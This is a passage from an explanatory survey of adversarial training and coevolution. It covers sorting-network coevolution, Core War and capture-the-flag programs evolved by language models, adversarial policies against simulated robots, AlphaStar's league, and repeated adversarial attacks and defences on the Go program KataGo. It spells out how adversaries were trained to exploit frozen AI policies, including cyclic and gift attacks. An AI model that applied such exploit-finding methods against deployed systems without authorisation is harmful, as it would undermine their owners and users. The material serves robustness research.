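Each extra input doubles the number of lists. With 31 inputs there are about 2.1 billion, and an exact check is still feasible. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), an AI research agent used the zero-one principle while trying to beat the record of 180 comparisons for that size. It found no smaller network, but it confirmed that deleting any one of the 180 comparisons breaks the record network.

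### How coevolution goes wrong

Later researchers found that two populations can compete for thousands of generations without either getting better in general. One reason is *cycling*. Pagie and Mitchell, in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, discuss a task in which the learner must decide whether a string of 149 digits has more zeros or ones. Suppose most learners always answer 0. Strings with mostly ones defeat them and take over the test population. Learners that always answer 1 then do best and take over, which favours strings with mostly zeros, and the cycle starts again. Each new type beats the opponents it meets, but a learner that always gives the same answer is right only about half the time.

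*Forgetting* is the loss of an ability that current opponents do not test. If the tests for three-number networks no longer include the list 1, 1, 0, a mutation that removes the network's last comparison does not lower its score and may spread through the population. The loss becomes visible only if the list returns to the tests.

*Over-specialisation* occurs when individuals adapt so closely to their current opponents that they become worse against others. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved two populations of simulated creatures with jointed limbs. The creatures competed to get closer to a cube, and in each generation they faced only the current champion of the other population. The researchers later matched champions from every tenth generation against one another.

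In one run, the champion from about generation 110 beat every opposing champion in this sample, including those from later generations. But a creature that did even better against the opponent at the time replaced it. The other population soon evolved a way to beat the replacement and took the lead, although the discarded champion would have beaten these opponents too.

The fourth problem, *disengagement*, arises when one side wins every contest. For example, three networks might sort 90%, 60% and 10% of all lists. If the test population contains only lists that all three fail to sort, the networks all score zero, and selection cannot favour the best one.

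In *Learning lessons from the common cold*, Cartlidge and Bullock deliberately produced disengagement in a simple game. Each learner was a string of 100 zeros and ones, and its score was the number of ones. Each adversary had two such strings, and its score was the number of positions where at least one of them had a 1. The higher score won. Random strings would give the learner about 50 and the adversary about 75, so the adversary had a built-in advantage.

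In a typical run, both sides improved quickly and then stalled. From about generation 75 to generation 450, every adversary beat every learner, so there was no selection to preserve earlier gains, and mutations returned both sides to roughly the level of random strings. When Cartlidge and Bullock gave each adversary three strings, the two sides disengaged immediately and never recovered.

Tests for sorting networks have a similar advantage, because finding a list that a network fails to sort is much easier than finding a network that sorts it. In *A Host-Parasite Genetic Algorithm for Asymmetric Tasks*, Olsson evolved networks and tests in turn, switching whenever one side had overtaken the other. With six inputs, it took fewer than four generations on average to evolve a test that the best network failed, and 218 to evolve a network that passed it. With seven inputs, the averages were 10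 and 535.

### Rewarding an adversary that sometimes loses

Cartlidge and Bullock based their remedy for disengagement, *reduced virulence*, on the biology of parasites. A parasite that spreads through contact between hosts, such as the common cold, benefits from keeping its host active. Similarly, their method gives an adversary the highest reward for winning most of its contests but not all. In their experiments, the reward was highest when the learner succeeded 25% of the time.

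If $x$ is the share of contests that the adversary wins, a simple curve with this property is

$$f(x) = \frac{2x}{v} - \frac{x^2}{v^2}$$

where $v$ is the share at which the reward is highest. With $v = 0.75$, an adversary that wins three-quarters of its contests receives a reward of 1. One that wins them all receives $2/0.75 - 1/0.75^2 \approx 0.89$, which is no more than it would get for winning half. With $v = 1$, the reward keeps rising until $x = 1$, so selection favours the adversary with the most wins, as in ordinary coevolution.

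In the counting game, reduced virulence kept the two sides engaged in every run, even when the adversaries had three strings. Both sides also reached higher counts than under the ordinary reward. Cartlidge and Bullock then tried the method on 13-input sorting networks with 45 comparisons, the fewest known to be enough. They measured the share of all possible inputs that the best network sorted, averaged over 30 runs. Reduced virulence clearly helped in populations of 25, and the benefit shrank as populations grew to 50 and 100.

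This fits the theory, since a small population is more likely to lose every contest by chance. But Cartlidge and Bullock call the results suggestive rather than conclusive, because the evolution of sorting networks is too complex to analyse easily.

Under reduced virulence, an attack that defeats every learner in the population gets a smaller reward than one that defeats three-quarters of them, so the adversary may lose the attacks that the learners most need to withstand. Cartlidge and Bullock suspect that keeping virulence fixed is why their learners never reached a perfect score in the counting game. They proposed lowering it only when the two sides begin to disengage. Regret-based methods, a later approach, instead reward the adversary for failures that a better learner could have avoided.

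### Keeping old tests

Learners can still forget when the contest is kept close. To prevent this, old tests have to stay in use after the population has moved on. Olsson gives an example with two learners, A and B, and two tests, where A passes only the first test and B passes only the second. A procedure that keeps one test at a time can alternate between A and B forever. If it keeps both tests, it has to continue searching until it finds a learner that passes both.

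Olsson turns this into a procedure with a guarantee:

1. Find a learner that passes every test in the archive.
2. Find a test that this learner fails, and add it to the archive.
3. Repeat until no such test exists.

A rejected learner can never be accepted again, because the archive contains a test it fails. If the number of possible learners is finite and one of them is perfect, the procedure must eventually find a perfect one. Like the double oracle method, the procedure assumes that each search succeeds whenever there is something to find, which evolutionary search can't guarantee.

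Olsson tested an evolutionary version on sorting networks with six and seven inputs. On average, it examined fewer than two-thirds as many individuals as simple coevolution before finding a perfect network, but it used more contests between networks and tests, so the saving in computing time is less certain. The archive had room for 30 tests, and no run filled it. Larger problems may need far more, and discarding even one test can bring the cycle back.

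The *hall of fame*, which Rosin and Belew proposed in 1997, is a simpler archive. It keeps the champion from each generation, and new individuals compete against these old champions as well as current opponents. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano, who evolved predators and prey with and without a hall of fame. With it, newer individuals were significantly better at outperforming their own ancestors, but they were not stronger overall, and in some conditions they lost to individuals that had evolved without it.

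Rosin and Belew also changed how victories are scored. Under *competitive fitness sharing*, the learners that defeat an opponent divide one point equally. If nine learners defeat an easy opponent, each gets one-ninth of a point, while a learner that alone defeats a hard opponent gets the full point. A learner with a rare ability can therefore survive even if it is otherwise mediocre. Their *shared sampling* chooses opponents in a similar way, favouring those that defeat learners the rest of the sample cannot. Pagie and Mitchell list fitness sharing among the techniques behind successful uses of coevolution, because it helps keep a population diverse.

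Another way to limit the size of an archive is to keep only tests that some learners pass and others fail, since only these help show which learner is better. Jaśkowski and Krawiec, in *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*, also look for tests that measure the same skill at different levels of difficulty. If every learner that fails an easier test also fails a harder one, the two tests can go on the same scale. A small version of the game Nim has nine distinct opposing strategies, but two scales holding only four of them are enough to show whether one learner is at least as good as another.

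Their archive keeps one test from each scale and any others needed to preserve the differences between the best learners. It outperformed two earlier archive methods on a class of artificial problems. But it can build scales only from tests that evolution has already produced, so it has no scale for a skill that none of those tests measured.

### Spreading the populations over a grid

Hillis's grid may also have helped to prevent cycling. When individuals compete and reproduce only with their neighbours, different regions can contain different learners and tests, so a type that dies out in one region may survive in another. Pagie and Mitchell cite earlier work on the majority task in which Pagie and Hogeweg ran the same grid with and without continually mixing individuals across it. The populations evolved high-quality solutions without mixing but could fall into cycles with it.

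Pagie and Mitchell's own experiment used a grid throughout and varied the source of the tests. Each learner was a *cellular automaton*, a ring of 149 cells that starts with the digits of the string. At every step, each cell updates its digit based on its current digit and those of the three cells on each side. The automaton gives its answer by turning every cell to 0 or every cell to 1.

A crude strategy treats a block of about seven identical digits as a sign of which digit is in the majority. For example, it might answer 0 unless it finds a long enough block of ones, which it then expands to fill the ring. Better strategies combine information from different parts of the string. The table shows how often each kind of test led to one of these better strategies.

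| Source of the test strings | Runs that found a better strategy, out of 100 | Average accuracy of the best such learners |
|---|---|---|
| New random strings in every generation | 2 | not reported |
| Evolving strings | 86 | 76% |
| Evolving numbers of ones, with the digits in random order | 23 | 80% |

The evolving strings were effective because they exploited the crude strategy. Many consisted mostly of zeros but contained a misleading block of ones, or the reverse. In the third version, evolution could change the number of ones in a test string but not their positions, so misleading blocks could no longer evolve, and far fewer runs succeeded.

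The learners from those 23 runs were nonetheless slightly more accurate on random strings. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that the fully evolving tests had led learners to adapt to unusual strings at the expense of ordinary ones. An adversary can therefore force learners to abandon a bad strategy and still leave them less general than a milder adversary would. The learners also did not become immune to the adversary. In one run that Pagie and Mitchell examined closely, the learners misclassified the evolving strings more often than random strings with the same number of ones, right up to the end.

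### Measuring generalisation without an exhaustive check

The majority task has $2^{149}$ possible strings, so these accuracy figures are estimates from random samples, as Chong, Tiño and Yao recommend. The result depends on the sampling method. If every proportion of ones is equally likely, many strings have a large majority, and the crude strategy does fairly well. It does much worse when each digit is an independent coin toss, because the zeros and ones are then nearly balanced. Pagie and Mitchell measured accuracy on coin-toss samples.

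A score against current opponents would be even less informative, because learners in a cycling population keep winning and losing contests without lasting improvement. One alternative is to match the champions of all generations against one another, as Miconi and Channon did with a sample of every tenth generation. This shows when a population has lost an ability, but all the opponents come from the same run. Miconi and Channon compare relying on such a test to confusing the training set with the test set.

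They therefore brought in opponents from a second run. The two runs had four populations in total, and each champion faced 150 champions from the other three populations. Two champions, from about generations 340 and 360 of the first run, beat almost all of their opponents. The champion from about generation 110, which had beaten every opponent in its own run, did much worse.

The second run was even more misleading when judged on its own. Some champions in one of its populations beat every opponent they had evolved alongside, which no champion in the first run's corresponding population did. But after about generation 100, champions from that first-run population beat far more of the 150 opponents. The perfect records came from facing weaker opposition, which could also inflate the records of programs that language models have since evolved to fight one another in the game Core War.

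## Does facing many opponents prepare a learner for strangers?

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Players have written hundreds of programs for it, which can be used to test a newly evolved program against opponents it didn't face while evolving. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model to evolve programs against a growing list of earlier winners, then tested the new programs against human-written ones.

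### Evolving programs for Core War

The simulated computer has a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. Every program starts at a random cell, and the programs take turns executing one instruction. They can overwrite any cell, including those that hold an opponent's code. One instruction, DAT, ends any process that executes it, so a simple attack is to scatter DAT instructions through the memory and wait for the opponent to execute one. Some programs protect themselves by starting many processes, because an opponent then has to stop them all. Others copy themselves around the memory, or search for the opponent before attacking.

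At each step, the programs that are still running share a fixed reward. If two programs fight and both survive to the end, each gets 1 point in total. If one crashes the other halfway through, it gets 1.5 points and its opponent gets 0.5.

Digital Red Queen builds up its list of opponents in rounds:

1. Start with one human-written program.
2. Evolve a new program to do as well as possible against it. A language model writes and modifies the candidates. The search keeps the best candidate of each behavioural type, defined by how many processes a program starts and how much memory it uses.
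3. Freeze the winner and add it to the list.
4. Evolve the next program against opponents from the list, and return to step 3.

The *history length*, $K$, is the number of recent winners that a new program faces. With $K = 1$, it faces only the previous winner. The past winners work like a hall of fame, except that the new program fights them all in the same battle.

### Specialists and generalists

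As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues ran a single round against each of 294 human-written programs. Of these, 283 (96.3%) lost to or tied with at least one evolved program, but each evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of the 294 on average. The 96.3% figure would matter to a player who could study the opponent and then choose the right evolved program, but a single program facing a stranger has only its own strategy.

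The researchers then ran the method for many rounds from each of 96 human-written starting programs. They measured each winner's *generality*, the share of 317 human-written programs that it beats or ties one on one. Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length they tried. One winner, selected to show how well the method can do, beat 254 of the 317 programs, tied 14 and lost to 49, for a generality of 84.54%.

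Kumar and colleagues call the 317 programs unseen but do not say whether they excluded the 96 starting programs. But each run trained against only one human-written program, so an overlap could change a winner's generality by at most one program in 317, or about 0.3 percentage points.

Lengthening the history from $K = 1$ to $K = 10$ cut the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the evolved programs by 77%.

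It is harder to say how much of the rise in generality came from facing more opponents, since generality also rose with $K = 1$. Each round's search began with all the earlier winners as candidates, so even a program that faced one opponent could inherit code from all the earlier rounds. Later winners also came after more rounds of search, so part of their advantage over the baseline may come from longer evolution rather than from new opponents.

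The winners from runs that began with different programs also became more alike in how well they did against each human-written opponent, although their code did not become more similar. This might mean that the runs were approaching a general-purpose strategy. But the convergence is weak and visible only in statistics over many runs. According to the curve Kumar and colleagues fitted, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

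The human-written programs were new to the winners, but they were not written to beat these particular winners. Within a run, every winner except the last became a target for later rounds, and nobody trained a new adversary against the last one. The baseline suggests that a targeted search would often succeed, since it produced at least a tie against nearly every human-written program. An attacker may not need to search, because the selected winner already loses to 49 existing programs.

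### A fresh adversary against a trained robot

Earlier work on simulated robots had shown that a new adversary can greatly change a learner's results. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked learners that other researchers had trained by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. These learners had therefore already faced many versions of their opponents over 680 million to 1,360 million time steps of training.

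In one game, a humanoid robot has to run past another robot to reach a finish line. The runner's usual opponent stopped it in 47% of games. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new adversary against it for 20 million steps. This adversary stopped the runner in 86% of games. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, never standing up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

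When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against it. The adversary had been winning because its posture affected the runner's neural network, not because it got in the way. Strangers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so the runner was vulnerable to an opponent trained to beat it but not to unusual behaviour alone.

Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner against this adversary, whose share of wins fell to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first had originally. It used a different tactic, lying down so that the runner tripped over it. The retraining seems to have protected the runner against attacks that confuse it from a distance, but not against physical interference.

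A runner hardened by training only against the adversary also lost its ability to play against its usual opponent. Training against both reduced the damage, but the usual opponent still won 57% of games, up from 48% before the hardening.

### More opponents

Adding opponents to training increases their number, and may also introduce older versions and more varied play. In the accounts department, a second adversary that also forges senders adds an opponent but no new kind of trick.

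In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) tested how the number of adversaries in training affects a learner's robustness. Their learners controlled simulated walking robots, while an adversary added small disturbances to the robots' movements. One adversary may not be enough, because the robot can learn a defense that works only against that adversary. For example, if a robot is walking east and the adversary blows wind at it from the north, the robot learns to lean north, which makes it less stable when the wind stops or changes direction. With several adversaries, a robot that leans against one is easily unbalanced by another that pushes the opposite way.

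The researchers started the adversaries from different random points but did not reward them for differing from one another. They then tested each learner against adversaries from other training runs. Learners trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against those from other runs, while learners trained against three did well against both their own adversaries and the others. However, the adversaries from other runs had trained against other learners, so this test is easier than facing a new adversary trained against the learner being tested.

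Each of the three adversaries might also have been weak. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore tested the learners on robots with altered friction in different body parts, changes that the training adversaries probably could not imitate. The table shows average reward over these tests (higher is better). Some of the learners in it trained without an adversary, and some of those trained with randomly varied friction and mass.

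| Training | Hopper (one leg) | Half-cheetah (two legs) | Ant (four legs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Random friction and mass | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

More adversaries helped a great deal on the hopper, moderately on the half-cheetah and hardly at all on the ant. On the hopper, the benefit peaked at three adversaries, perhaps because the total amount of training was fixed, so each additional adversary left less training for the others.

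Random variation did best on two of the robots, but it required the designers to know in advance which physical properties might change. It also failed badly on the half-cheetah, where the learner became very good at low friction and much worse elsewhere. A learner trained to maximize its average score across varied conditions can still score well this way, whereas a worst-case adversary would target the conditions it handles poorly.

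In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) used fresh adversaries and gave every training opponent as much training as the learner. They measured robustness by how much training a new attacker needed to outscore the frozen learner.

One of the games was laser tag, with the scoring changed to make it zero-sum. A new attacker needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to beat learners trained by self-play for 25 million steps. It needed almost twice as long to beat learners trained against 80 opponents. The results were noisy, but robustness generally increased with the number of opponents, with smaller gains as that number grew.

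Training a learner and 80 opponents takes 81 times as much computation as self-play, but the extra robustness did not quite double the computation an attacker needed. Attackers that kept training also eventually beat the learners trained with many opponents, on average. Against the self-play learners, attackers tended to get worse after about 20 million steps, perhaps because their training was unstable. That decline offers little protection in practice, since an attacker can stop training as soon as it is ahead.

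In Czempin and Gleave's other game, one player has to work out from the opponent's movements which of two landmarks is the real target. Training against two opponents protected the learner as well as training against 16. A new attacker needed at least as much training as the learner to outscore it, and even with twice as much training the attacker was not especially strong. Czempin and Gleave suggest that this game has only a handful of broad strategies, while laser tag allows many more variations. If so, the number of opponents a learner needs depends on how many ways there are to play, and extra opponents help only if they play in new ways.

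### Older opponents

Older opponents mainly prevent forgetting, as experiments with AlphaStar show. AlphaStar is a Google DeepMind system that reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a simplified version of AlphaStar's training (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). They recorded each learner's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, against a set of test opponents. They also recorded its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

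Self-play against current versions alone gave a rating of 1,519, but the learner's lowest win rate against past versions was 46%. When training included older versions, that figure rose to between 69% and 71%. Playing only against past versions, chosen with equal probability, reduced the rating to 1,143, because many games were against versions the learner already beat almost every time and so taught it little. Choosing the hardest past versions more often brought the rating to 1,273. Splitting the games evenly between current versions and hard past ones gave the highest rating, 1,540, and kept the learner from forgetting much about how to beat past versions.

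The learner forgot much less than it did under plain self-play, but its rating was only 21 points higher. Remembering how to beat its own past versions does not necessarily help a learner against an opponent that plays unlike any of them. The runner that Gleave and colleagues defeated had also trained against old opponents.

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains against strangers from a method that keeps past winners as opponents. The system, FAMOU, uses a language model to rewrite programs that play capture the flag with three simulated boats on each side. Whenever it finds a new champion, it adds that champion to the opponents for later programs. It also doubles the weight of the champion's hardest opponent and judges promising programs on 20 games per opponent instead of three.

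Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with two other systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, which use a fixed set of opponents. All three started from the same handwritten programs and used the same language model. The researchers then tested the resulting programs against five opponents used in training and five that were not.

| System | Win rate against familiar opponents | Win rate against unseen opponents |
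|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| OpenEvolve | 68.8% | 31.2% |

A developer who looked only at results against familiar opponents would have chosen ShinkaEvolve, which lost almost two-thirds of its games against strangers. A program evolved by FAMOU also did well against other teams' entries in a 2026 competition, finishing first in the physical-boat contest and third in simulation.

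The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from keeping past champions, because FAMOU also used more computation than its rivals. All three systems had the same number of search steps, but FAMOU played more games per step. Li and colleagues also removed FAMOU's features one at a time, using a different language model. On a combined measure of wins and scoring margin over all ten opponents, the full system scored 0.521, compared with 0.450 without past champions and 0.385 without the longer evaluations. More reliable measurement may therefore have mattered more than additional opponents, although each of these variants had only one run.

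The five unseen opponents were also fixed, handwritten programs. As in Core War, nobody trained a fresh adversary against the result.

### Opponents that play differently

AlphaStar's full training system, called the *league*, was designed to produce opponents that exposed different weaknesses. It had three kinds of player:

- *Main agents* were the learners that the researchers wanted to make strong. They played against themselves and past members of the league, with more games against opponents that beat them.
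- *Main exploiters* trained against the main agents. They did not need to be good players in general, only to find a weakness that the main agents would then have to fix.
- *League exploiters* trained against past players from the whole league and looked for strategies that none of them could beat.

The researchers periodically reset exploiters to a network that imitated human players, so that the exploiters would look for new weaknesses instead of refining attacks on old ones. The league grew to almost 900 players over 44 days.

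In the simplified setting, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. These gains are much larger than the 21 points from mixing older versions into self-play. With the same additions, a measure of how well the whole league resists exploitation rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. But each addition also put more players into the league, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the exploiters' objectives from the effect of having more players.

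The full league's main agents also did better against strangers as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues tested them against a separate group of players, which had been trained to follow particular human strategies and kept out of the league. On the public StarCraft server, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

These human opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, because it played under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches did not directly measure whether people could learn to exploit it over repeated games. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, thought AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before (Garisto, 2019).

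A more recent experiment separates variety among opponents from the number of past copies of the learner. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents to play Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. The training pool began with 30 fixed opponents, including players trained by other methods, a bot that follows handwritten rules and a player that moves at random. The pool also gained a copy of the learner every 10,000 games, or about 125 copies over 1.25 million games, so the learner increasingly played against itself.

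In one version of the training, at least 40% of the learner's opponent selections had to come from the fixed opponents, and the set-up otherwise matched the baseline. Ananda Kumar tested the resulting agents against the random player, the rule-based bot and two language models. Of the five training recipes he compared, this one produced the agents that were hardest for each of the four to beat. Only the language models were strangers, because the random player and the bot had been in the training pool.

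The same agents finished 17.7th on average in a 20-agent playoff among the strongest trained agents. Most of their opponents there were also strangers, but these opponents played much better than the language models, which lost to the trained agents by at least 6.5 games to one. Practice against varied but mostly weak opponents made the agents better at beating weak strangers but did not prepare them for strong ones.

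## Did repeated adversarial training close the gaps in Go programs?

The best Go programs play far better than any human. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that beat one of them in 97% of games, even though the adversary itself lost to human amateurs. Developers and researchers have since trained Go programs against this adversary and its successors, then tested the resulting programs against new adversaries.

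### Why Go is a favourable test

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, expected robustness to be easier to achieve in Go than in most other settings, because the programs are already far above human level and an attacker has at most 362 legal moves each turn. Go is also zero-sum, so a program that trains by self-play always faces an opponent trying to win. Wang and colleagues, however, acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

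Both groups attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's December 2023 network needs only 64 visits to play better than the best humans.

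### Training an adversary against a frozen program

Wang and colleagues' adversary could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position, but it could not read the network's parameters. Training had four main steps:

1. Start the adversary with a random network, which encourages it to explore unusual play.
2. Let it play against a frozen early version of KataGo, and train it only on its own moves.
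3. Whenever the adversary searches ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Once the adversary wins often enough, replace the opponent with a later version of KataGo, and eventually with one that searches more.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, because KataGo passed while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then hand-coded a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when passing could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. The rule also blocks early-passing attacks that nobody has found, since it removes the move they all depend on.

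The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and found the *cyclic attack*. The adversary places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. When it fills the last empty point next to the ring, it captures the whole ring and usually wins the game.

KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first. But its network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

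The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a search that takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimate for training KataGo.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned it from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players have beaten several more leading Go programs with cyclic attacks.

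### Training on hand-made positions

From December 2022, KataGo's official training started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other versions of the attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network using 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then resumed training the adversary, this time against KataGo networks that had trained on these positions. Its win rate recovered to 47% over 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The adversary still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

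Tseng and colleagues also attacked later networks. A new version of the adversary won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from these games to the training data in February 2024, and by May this adversary's win rate had fallen to 3%. But the researchers then trained another cyclic adversary, which used a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

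Tseng and colleagues give a higher figure in their introduction: fine-tuning (further training) raised the original adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. They do not say there how much search the learner used.

They also found an attack that does not involve a ring. In the *gift attack*, the adversary sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

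The gift adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much computation as KataGo. Its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits. KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so self-play and the cyclic adversaries had probably failed to expose the weakness for some time.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

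KataGo's training used few adversarial positions, and people had to write or select them. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried a more intensive method, starting from the original KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the learner against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved learner. The learner played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

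With at least 16 visits, each learner usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The training data included games from every earlier round, which probably helped prevent forgetting. But the learners rarely won every game, even though the adversaries played poor Go apart from their one attack.

The researchers tested the final learner against three adversaries it had never faced. One was the last adversary in the series, which they had trained against the final learner. The other two, the *atari adversary* and the *stalling adversary*, also trained against the final learner, but without access to the learners from earlier rounds. The atari adversary started from an early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack. It is named for leaving many of its stones in atari, which means the opponent could capture them on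 the next move. The stalling adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary and learned to pass for its first few moves.

| Adversary | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last in the series | not given | 59% | 42% |
| Atari adversary | 81% | 4% | not given |
| Stalling adversary | 91% | 5% | not given |

All three used cyclic attacks. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, describes a game in which the last adversary beat the final learner at 65,536 visits. By move 39 the adversary had placed four stones in a diamond near the centre, and by move 80 the learner had completed a ring around them. When the adversary finished surrounding the ring on move 193, the learner could no longer save it. The adversary captured the ring on move 231.

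The series also shows how a weak adversary can make a learner look robust. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly against learners that used 16 visits or more. A developer who stopped after round eight could have concluded that the defence was working. But the last adversary beat every learner in the series, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the weaker adversaries got stuck on poor versions of the attack.

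The training also weakened the learner's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won 66% of games against the learner, although the learner still played far above human level.

### A different kind of network

KataGo's developer suggested that the problem might lie in its *convolutional* network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Such a network might learn a local rule for whether stones are safe that fails on a large ring. A *transformer* can compare distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professional players.

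This program had no adversarial training, so it tests the explanation rather than the training method. The original cyclic adversary, which had never played against this program, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the program, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

The transformer also misjudged rings on small boards, where distance should matter less. The researchers constructed a position with a ring on an 11-by-11 board that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right.

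Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the gaps, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suspect self-play, because a program that plays only opponents like itself may rarely explore unusual positions.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. They played 30 games against the original cyclic adversary from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary won 70.4% of games against a purely convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one.

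Both networks had learned from a million games between strong human players, not from self-play. The convolutional network's poor result suggests that avoiding self-play is not enough to prevent the weakness, perhaps because strong players seldom create such rings. The mixed network's better result is harder to interpret because Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also looked fairly safe until an adversary trained against it.

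### Robustness measured by the attacker's costs

No Go program can play perfectly on a full-sized board, so some winning attack will always exist. Tseng and colleagues therefore also measure how much computation it takes to train one. For a program $\pi$, they define its *training-compute robustness* at level $p$ as

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{t \in T}\ \{\,\text{compute}(t) : \text{win rate of } t \text{ against } \pi \ge 1-p\,\}$$

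Here $T$ is the set of possible ways to train an adversary that uses no more computation per move than $\pi$. At $p = 0.5$, $R_p(\pi)$ can never exceed the computation used to train $\pi$, because a copy of $\pi$ would win half the games. Each successful attack gives only an upper limit on $R_p(\pi)$, because another attack may need less training.

The atari adversary took 1,401 GPU-days to train, where a GPU-day is one day of computation on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor. This is just under 5% of the 28,296 GPU-days that Tseng and colleagues count for the final learner. Of that total, 21,681 went into the original KataGo's ordinary training, and most of the rest went into training adversaries. The learner's own additional training took only 282 GPU-days over all nine rounds, about a fifth of what the atari adversary took.

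The nine rounds did not increase the computation needed to attack the learner at low levels of search. The atari adversary won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary learned to exploit the original KataGo. At 4,096 visits, however, its win rate levelled off at about 4%, whereas the original adversary reached 97% against the undefended program. Wang and colleagues also found that each gain in win rate took more computation against KataGo's adversarially trained networks than against earlier ones.

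The atari adversary might have improved with more training, because progress in such training is hard to predict. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that also worked at high levels of search. The last adversary in the nine-round series trained only against learners using up to 512 visits, yet it won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

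Search helps the learner defend itself, but more against some attacks than others. Tseng and colleagues compared each adversary with a copy of the learner limited to 512 visits. The learner needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat this copy, even though the adversaries played much worse Go overall. The gift and atari attacks lost effectiveness much faster as search increased.

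Pelrine's own success also varied by attack. He could reproduce the gift attack against KataGo at one visit, but failed at 256 and 512. The attack with the larger ring worked on his third attempt against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, whereas an earlier cyclic attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits.

### What the learner did and did not learn

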